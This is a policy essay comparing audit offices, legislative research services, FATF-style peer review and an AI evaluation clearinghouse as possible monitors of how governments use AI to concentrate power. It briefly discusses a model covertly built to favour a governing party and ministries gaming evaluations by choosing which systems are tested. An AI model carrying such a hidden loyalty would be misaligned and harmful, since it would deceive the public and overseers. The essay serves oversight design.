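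A long term would also protect a bad appointee. If Trump appointed a loyalist and the Senate agreed, that person could stay until the 2040s. A later Congress could pass a resolution of removal only with the next president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The acting arrangement may also last a long time. Dodaro was acting head for more than two and a half years before the Senate confirmed him in 2010.

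The change of leadership came during what Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) calls a clash with the White House. The dispute was mainly about whether the administration was unlawfully withholding funds that Congress had voted for. GAO rules on such cases, and in 2025 it ruled against the administration several times. That April, Dodaro told senators that GAO had 39 such inquiries open and that some agencies were not answering its questions. Later that year, Russell Vought, the president's budget director, said GAO should not exist.

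House Republicans also tried to cut GAO's budget, with a 2026 spending bill that would have reduced it from about $812 million to $415 million. Congress kept the old amount, but GAO spent months facing the loss of about half its budget while it was investigating the president. In May 2025, GAO refused to let the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting operation, place a team inside it. GAO could refuse because it is not part of the executive branch, while the US center could hardly have done the same.

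Congress can scrutinize GAO without attacking it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026) asked a House committee to use a February hearing to examine GAO as well as the agencies it audits. The request is reasonable, since an auditor that nobody checks can become slow or complacent. Such scrutiny would be worrying only if Congress did it because of what GAO had found.

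### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members of Congress and their staff. Its analysts write confidential memoranda for individual members and neutral reports on almost any subject. CRS has published the reports since 2018. The analysts work mostly from public sources. A committee can authorise them to demand records from an agency on its behalf, but they do not carry out inspections.

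CRS is also easier for a president to influence than GAO, because it belongs to the Library of Congress and the president appoints the Librarian. Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025 and named his deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, her temporary replacement. The Library did not accept Blanche, and Robert Newlen, a senior Library official, took charge instead. The Justice Department has since argued in court that the Library is part of the executive branch. If judges agree, CRS's status as Congress's own research service may not protect it much.

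A legislative research service could still help with monitoring by comparing what agencies report each year or explaining what a new surveillance law permits. Its confidential work would be less useful to the public, because a member who receives an awkward memorandum can keep it private.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office with more technical depth, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It set up OTA in 1972 because members felt they had to rely on the executive branch for advice about matters like supersonic aircraft and missile defence. OTA produced about 750 studies before it closed in 1995.

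OTA's governing board is worth copying. It had six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director to a six-year term. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, but the board had to approve them, so a party could not launch an inquiry purely to embarrass its opponents. For each study, OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and stakeholders, sent drafts out for review, and set out policy options without recommending one.

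On an equally divided board, one party can block a study of its own president, which could be a problem for a monitor. The Office of Technology Assessment avoided paralysis partly because its subjects were usually less partisan than whether a president is escaping control. A statute could reduce the risk by requiring the monitor to produce its main indicators every year, leaving the board to decide only on extra inquiries.

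OTA did challenge presidents. In 1988 it warned that the software for Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield might fail catastrophically in its first real use. The public version of the report was incomplete because the Pentagon would not clear some of the material for release. A monitor of military AI would do similar work and face similar disputes over secrecy.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that Congress could cut its own spending. OTA cost about $22 million a year and had few voters to defend it. Critics said its studies took too long, often more than a year, and duplicated work others could do. Some conservatives also still held its missile-defence reports against it. The House voted at one point to keep a smaller version of OTA, but the final budget gave it only enough money to close.

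Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive OTA just by funding it, and supporters have proposed this repeatedly. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 spending bill, but the Senate did not accept it. That year Democrat Mark Takano and Republican Thom Tillis backed a bill to modernise the office, partly by letting individual members ask it for help. GAO has expanded its team of scientists and engineers, which weakens the case for a separate office. A revived OTA would also have no general right to inspect an agency that refused to cooperate, whereas GAO's scientists can use GAO's powers.

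### The National Audit Office

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) is probably the best-protected body considered so far. Its head, the comptroller and auditor general, is an officer of the House of Commons and serves a single ten-year term. The prime minister proposes the appointment but needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, by convention an opposition MP. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove the auditor. A commission of MPs, rather than the Treasury, examines the NAO's budget.

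The auditor decides what to investigate and when to publish, and has a right to the documents that an audit reasonably requires. The NAO also audits the accounts of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so its staff already include people cleared to see secret spending. However, the National Audit Act of 1983 does not entitle the auditor to question the merits of a policy's objectives. The NAO could report that one office can alter a border system without anyone else's approval, and that the Home Office has no record of who has done so, but it could not say that the home secretary has too much power.

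The NAO surveyed 87 public bodies for a general report on AI, published in March 2024, and found that 37 percent were using AI and 70 percent were testing or planning it. The Public Accounts Committee took up the subject and complained a year later that departments had published only 33 records of their algorithmic tools. There are now 125. Departments knew that MPs were tracking the number, but the increase is not all due to the committee, since ministers had already made the records compulsory.

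The NAO's work on the Department for Work and Pensions is closer to monitoring. In July 2023 it reported that the department used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for benefit advances, and warned that the department had only a limited ability to test whether the system treated groups unfairly. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal assessment, released under freedom of information law, which found that the system selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said that a person always made the final decision.

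So an audit office found that a ministry had failed to test for bias well before the public saw evidence of that bias. It did this during routine work on the department's accounts, without a minister's permission, and Peter Kyle later put bias outside the UK institute's focus. However, the NAO did not measure the bias, and the evidence of it came from the department after campaigners asked for it.

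### Parliament's researchers

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, resembles OTA but is much smaller. MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. Its advisers interview experts and write short, reviewed briefings, several on AI. The House of Commons Library does similar work, including Rough's October 2026 briefing on AI safety.

These briefings help MPs ask better questions, and they can be published without a minister's approval. But neither POST nor the Library can make a department hand over documents, so if a department keeps a system secret, their researchers will learn about it no sooner than the public does.

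### Two committees report on AI

Select committees can demand documents and question witnesses. Two of them published reports on AI in autumn 2026 and reached quite different views of where the danger lies.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights looked at the state as well as companies. Its inquiry lasted more than a year and received over 70 written submissions. The report has 59 numbered findings, including 20 recommendations to the government, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The committee notes that public bodies already use AI to detect benefit fraud, predict crime and identify people's faces in public, and that British law has no equivalent of the committee's proposed prohibitions.

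It would ban some uses, such as inappropriate profiling, and require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Anyone using a system that significantly affects people would have to tell them it is in use and what it is for. These duties would apply along the whole supply chain, so they should cover both a ministry that uses a high-risk system and the company that built it.

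The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also rejects the common defence that an automated decision has a human "in the loop" if that person has no meaningful influence. A monitor would face the same problem in counting the decisions that officials can really block. The benefits department's assurance that a person makes the final decision is weak evidence of such influence until somebody checks how often that person disagrees with the software.

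The committee notes that the UK institute has no statutory power, and wants a new, independent statutory body to receive complaints, monitor AI's harms and risks, and punish offenders. It emphasises powers to hold "AI providers to account", but a monitor of power concentration would need equally clear powers over ministries. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 and had not appeared by 17 November.

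The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more concerned with dangerous models. It proposes new powers over developers, a legal duty on them to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It praises the institute's expertise and wants to protect the institute's access to models and ability to recruit. It treats the institute as part of the response to risks from companies, but says little about who should monitor the state.

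One reason may be that the committee's job is to scrutinise a single department and its public bodies. MPs who want to know about AI in prisons, tax offices and the army would have to work through several committees. The human rights committee can examine any part of government, but it has many other subjects to cover and usually moves on after a report, whereas a monitor has to ask the same questions every year.

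### How far do they pass the five tests?

Audit offices do best on the tests that the institutes fail.

| Test | GAO | NAO | CRS and POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Federal programmes, with limits on intelligence | Central government, but not the merits of policy | Almost any subject, but no inspections |
| Access | Legal right to records, with some exceptions | Legal right to records | Mostly public or volunteered material |
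| Independence | President nominates the head but cannot dismiss them | Both Houses must agree to a dismissal | Work for the legislature; the president appoints CRS's parent Librarian |
| Publication | Publishes most unclassified reports | Auditor decides when to publish | Publish briefings; CRS memoranda stay confidential |
| Competence | Strong on records and procedures, some scientists | Strong on records and procedures | Strong on explaining research |

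Their biggest weakness is limited access to AI companies. Both audit offices can examine some contractors' records, because they audit public spending. GAO could therefore study what the Pentagon agreed with an AI supplier, unless secrecy prevented it. But neither office has the right to ask OpenAI or Anthropic which executives use an unreleased model for the company's own purposes, since no public money is involved. A legislature would have to give the auditors that right or find someone else to do the job.

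Secrecy also limits what audit offices can publish. GAO can write a classified version of a report for Congress and a shorter one for the public, but the audited agency usually decides what is classified. Congress at least gets the full text, which is better than a report that goes only to the minister responsible.

### Would a legislature run by the governing party ask?

If the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may prefer not to know how the president uses AI. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons and therefore on most of its committees. An auditor that answers to such a legislature might be free to investigate but never be asked to.

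The two British committees are mildly reassuring. Labour held seven of the eleven seats on the business committee and six of the twelve on the human rights committee, and a Labour MP chaired each, yet both told a Labour government that its approach to AI was inadequate. In September Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. She promised to publish his answer along with her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

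But most of this pressure was on companies, where MPs and ministers have similar interests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that on 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then put their evidence straight to the developers. Nobody from a ministry gave similar testimony about the government's own use of AI. Almost seven weeks later, Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. He was right to raise this, but it didn't embarrass the prime minister.

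Ministers can also answer without saying much. When Liam Byrne wrote about the government's approach to AI regulation, Narayan sent him a copy of an article he had written for The Times. A committee can insist on more, but only if its members are willing to keep embarrassing their own side.

Auditors depend less on being asked. The NAO chooses its own subjects, and an opposition MP chairs the committee that takes up its findings. GAO can start work on its own authority, and its rules give a request from a committee's senior opposition member the same priority as one from the chair. A minority party can therefore usually get an audit started, but it cannot make the majority hold a hearing on the result or prevent the majority from cutting GAO's budget the next year. The press and voters can still use the published findings.

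A law requiring annual monitoring would be more dependable than waiting for either side of the legislature to take an interest. Auditors already examine departments' accounts every year, whether or not anyone in the majority wants them to, and a legislature could add a few AI indicators to those audits.

### Can auditors test models?

Auditors have already examined algorithms in some depth. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked the design, data, security and privacy effects of nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. Six did not meet its basic requirements, including a police system for predicting where crimes would happen, which the police had not checked for bias. Two years later the court counted 433 AI systems across 70 public bodies and found only about 5 percent of them in the government's public register.

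The NAO helped to write guidance on auditing AI with its Dutch, Finnish, German and Norwegian counterparts. GAO published its own framework for AI audits in 2021 and is now expanding its own use of AI. The strategy it adopted in August includes training its workforce and continuously monitoring its own systems (GAO 2026). Auditors who use AI every day should be harder to mislead about it, though finding a secret loyalty in a model is much harder than using one.

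Most questions about AI power concentration do not need that skill. Auditors can compare a border agency's rules with its user permissions to find out who can change the software, and they can read case files to see whether officials ever reject its advice. The Dutch court and the NAO have done similar work. Auditors can also make a department run a test and show the results, as the NAO's warning to the benefits department implied.

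That stops working when the department has a reason to want no problems found. If a minister had asked a supplier for a model that favoured the governing party, auditors could examine the contract and the logs and still miss it, because the evidence might appear only in the model's behaviour. Someone independent of the minister would have to test the version officials were using, and no audit office is known to have done that with one of the most advanced models.

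## What could institutes contribute if another body ran the monitor?

An audit office could publish findings about a ministry's AI while an AI safety institute did the technical testing. The minister could then not suppress a finding by stopping the institute's reports, but would still decide what the institute's staff work on. There are three main ways to divide the work. An audit office or parliamentary committee could commission tests from the institute, institutes in different countries could review each other's governments, or an independent clearinghouse could accredit and fund private evaluators who use the institutes' methods.

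To compare them, suppose an interior ministry ranks visa applications with a model, and no outside body has tested the version it uses.

| | Commissioned tests | Mutual review | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The auditor or committee | Governments, by agreeing on a common standard | The clearinghouse, through its standards for audits |
| Who owns the data | The ministry owns the model and logs, and the auditor owns the test results | The reviewed government, which shows visitors what it chooses | The developer, unless its agreement gives the clearinghouse a copy |
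| Who can block a finding | The institute's minister, by refusing the test, or the ministry, by classifying the result | Other governments, if they agree to change the report | A developer, by staying out, or whoever controls accreditation |
| If the government withdraws the institute's staff | The auditor must find other testers | Other countries can replace them | Private evaluators can continue with published tools |

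### Tests commissioned by an auditor

The auditor would ask the ministry for its model's cryptographic fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and ask the institute whether it had tested a model with the same fingerprint. If it had not, the auditor would ask the supplier whether anyone else had. A new fingerprint is not alarming in itself, because the supplier may have compressed the model to run on cheaper computers without changing its behaviour much. Even a match would leave some doubt, since the fingerprint does not cover the written instructions that the ministry gives the model.

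The auditor would therefore also commission a test from the institute, which could run past visa applications through both the ministry's copy, using the ministry's instructions, and a version the institute had already tested. If the two often gave different advice, the ministry would have to explain what it had changed and why.

Audit offices already have a legal right to most of the records involved, but that right may not extend to an institute in another part of government. The law should let the auditor bring in the institute's staff, and should make the test results the auditor's property so that the institute's minister cannot withhold them.

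A legislature could also ask for tests before a system goes into use. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress should have to approve some AI systems in the executive branch. If a few systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head, whom the Senate already confirms. A ministry that needed approval would have a strong reason to cooperate with testers. But a governing party with a comfortable majority might approve the system anyway.

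The main weakness of commissioned tests is that the testers still work for the executive. Congress created an independent testing office inside the Pentagon in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The law still requires the office to report to Congress every year, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying that some of its work was redundant.

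The US center is smaller still, so the plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House could alone interrupt a test for an auditor. Reuters also reported in October that President Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. An auditor who wanted the center to test an intelligence agency's model would be asking for help from an administration whose AI coordinator also oversees that agency.

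Fixed-term secondments would reduce this risk. The auditor would pay the testers and direct their work, and the institute could recall them only after several months' notice. If the institute refused to help, the auditor could still report that the ministry had no evidence of an outside test of its visa model, but readers would not learn whether the untested version behaved differently.

### Governments that review each other

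States already review each other through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other member countries check whether a country has the laws that FATF requires and whether they work in practice. They rate the country's effectiveness on 11 outcomes, from high to low. The country bears the burden of demonstrating that it complies (FATF 2022).

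The visit typically lasts 13 to 16 working days. The experts can meet banks and other private bodies without government officials if they think officials would discourage people from speaking openly. They disregard promised laws that will not be in force by the end of the visit.

A poor rating goes through at least 29 weeks of comments and meetings under FATF's October 2024 procedures. The assessors propose a rating in their first draft, and the country has four weeks to respond. They send a second draft to the country and to outside reviewers, who can criticise it but not change it. The assessors then meet the country's officials to try to settle their disagreements. FATF circulates the revised draft to all members, and officials select the main disputes for discussion, usually five and never more than seven.

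The members then meet in plenary and can change the text only by consensus, so a country needs more than the support of a few members to get a better rating. However, the plenary can also postpone a report that needs major changes. Once the plenary adopts the report, it is FATF's report and not just the assessors', which makes it harder for a government to dismiss as the opinion of a few foreign officials. FATF follows up more closely with countries whose systems need major improvements. It amended its procedures again in June 2026, so some of these deadlines may have changed.

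Politics can influence the result before the plenary, because the assessed country negotiates with the assessors over two drafts. The members who discuss its rating also know that other countries will later discuss theirs, so a government might be lenient now in the hope of leniency later. It might also be strict because it had to accept a strict report itself.

Politics was easier to see in a dispute over FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. In February 2018 the United States and several allies wanted to add Pakistan. According to press reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected at a first discussion, but China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections before a second one two days later. The gaps in Pakistan's controls had not changed in those two days. FATF added Pakistan to the list that June, and the decision may well have been right, because the gaps were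 real.

Governments can also use a bad report as an excuse to take more power. After FATF criticised Turkey in 2019, Turkey passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction that also let its interior minister suspend officials of civil-society groups under investigation for terrorism. A review of government AI could have a similar effect. For example, if it criticised several ministries for poor security, the head of government could respond by putting all their systems under one office.

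The international network of AI institutes could organise reviews like FATF's, but its members would first have to agree on what governments may do with AI. So far the network has concentrated on how to evaluate models. A modest first standard might require ministries to have someone outside the ministry test every model version they use for decisions about individuals.

Under that standard, visitors to the interior ministry would ask to see the test of its visa model. If officials could not produce one, the visitors could record the gap without showing that the model was biased or disloyal. But the ministry might replace the model several times before the report came out. FATF (2022) plans a six-year cycle for its current round, which is faster than earlier rounds but much too slow for tracking individual models. A finding that the ministry had no procedure for getting new versions tested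 would stay relevant for longer.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions, since it belongs to neither the United States nor China. That would be harder in a review of the US government, which interrupted the institute's access to new models in September. A team of experts from several countries would spread the risk of retaliation, and if one government recalled its expert, the others could finish the work.

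The team would have no effective way to respond if the reviewed government refused to let it in. FATF can put an uncooperative country on a list that makes foreign banks wary of it, but the network of AI institutes has no comparable penalty. Few governments would let even an ally inspect their most secret military or intelligence systems. Mutual review therefore seems best suited to systems used for benefits, policing and border control.

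### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to oversee private firms that audit AI developers. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors and accredit the firms that met them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits and help new auditing firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would also assign the auditor for each audit, so developers could not pick a lenient one.

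Good evidence supports that last safeguard. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, cites a study by Esther Duflo and her colleagues of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically underreported pollution. Other auditors were assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and supervised more closely. Their reports were more accurate, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the study does not show how much random assignment would achieve on its own.

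Some developers also support part of this approach. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic wants licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers shopping around for a favourable result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund, open only to assessors with strong internal security and a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses. It also recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person must check important decisions.

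Voluntary fees make the clearinghouse easier to start, but a company with something to hide could stay out, and a few large developers might supply so much of the money that the clearinghouse would worry about losing them. A bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead make verification mandatory for the most powerful models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, licensed private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the US center at least twice a year. A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier considered too dangerous. This would put more pressure on companies, but the president can direct the center, so verifiers monitoring AI power concentration would also need to send their reports to Congress.

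The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so the president could probably remove its leaders after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Wilf-Townsend argues that private auditors could still provide some insulation, especially if they had long contracts that the government could end only through a formal process. Industry fees would protect the clearinghouse's budget more than they would protect its leaders. The board that oversees American company auditors gets its money from a levy on companies and brokers, yet its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the new head of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked her to go.

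Accreditation could also be misused for political ends. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded research on AI risks. Checking for conflicts of interest is reasonable, because an evaluator's donors may have strong views about the companies it tests. But an administration could use the same check to exclude evaluators who had criticised it. Public accreditation criteria and a right of appeal to a court would make that harder.

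The proposal covers developers, so an auditor would normally have no right to inspect the interior ministry. The proposal could still help a monitor if the clearinghouse published the fingerprint of every version that an accredited auditor had tested. The monitor would use its own legal powers to get the fingerprint of the ministry's version and look for it among the published ones. The clearinghouse would not need to know about the search, so neither the ministry nor the developer could influence it by pressuring the clearinghouse. If the version was missing, the monitor would still need a tester with access to the ministry's copy to find out how it differed from the tested versions.

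An AI safety institute could help private evaluators by publishing its methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute define the requirements for evaluators of critical systems, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. If ministers moved the institute's staff to other work, evaluators could keep using Inspect, though someone would have to maintain it.

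### Requests, deadlines and refusals

The secret American framework for testing advanced models shows why a monitor would need rules from the start about what it may publish. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders don't know the criteria or who the evaluators are. Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

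The monitor should put every request for a test in writing and publish it. The request would name the ministry, the system and the questions, so that a minister could not quietly persuade the institute to answer an easier question. Publishing it immediately could give the ministry a chance to replace its model or delete its logs. The monitor should therefore wait until it has secured the model and the logs, but no longer than perhaps 30 days.

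The institute would also need a deadline for its results, such as 90 days. It would send them to the monitor and the ministry at the same time, and the ministry would have three weeks to correct errors or ask for secrets to be removed. FATF requires its assessors to respond to all substantive comments from outside reviewers, and a monitor could answer ministries' comments in the same way. If the institute missed the deadline, the monitor would publish the evidence it had and say what was missing.

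The monitor should also record every refusal, with the date, the reason and the name of the office responsible. It should include cases where a minister told the institute not to run a test, as well as cases where a ministry would not hand over its model. For a secret system, the public entry might give only the department and the type of evidence, while a cleared committee would see the rest.

In the visa example, the monitor might request a test on 1 March and publish the request on 31 March. In June, it could report that the ministry was using a version no outside body had tested, and that the institute had declined to test it, citing other priorities. The reason might be genuine, since institutes have limited staff. But if the institute gave the same reason for five ministries in a row and never for a company, Parliament would have good grounds to question the minister.

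These rules would work only if they were in law and applied to the minister as well as the institute. Otherwise a minister could avoid a recorded refusal by privately telling the institute's director not to accept requests.

### Could the institute's name mislead people?

Even as a supplier of tests, an institute could make an incomplete report look more reliable than it is. Suppose the interior ministry runs 12 AI systems and offers the institute the five that work best. All five pass, and the ministry announces that the national AI institute has tested its software. Few people ask about the other seven. Without the institute's tests, the public might have been more suspicious of the ministry's assurances.

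Wilf-Townsend describes a similar danger in private auditing, where an ineffective auditor's approval can make a developer look safer than it is. Credit-rating agencies did something similar for banks by giving risky securities high ratings, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. There are also doubts about the science of AI evaluation and the field's independence, as Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", which an institute's good reputation could encourage.

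The objection is strongest when the ministry chooses what the institute tests. A monitor could instead choose five of the 12 systems at random and publish the full list, giving only the number of secret entries. Any statement that used the institute's name would have to include the number of systems the institute had tested and the number the ministry had withheld. The institute should also be free to correct a misleading announcement without asking its minister. Some people would still read only the headline, but journalists and opposition politicians would have the figures to challenge it.

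Random selection works only if the monitor knows about all the systems. If an intelligence agency had an undisclosed thirteenth system, the institute's careful work on the other twelve could give the public false confidence. The monitor would have to state which departments it had no right to search.
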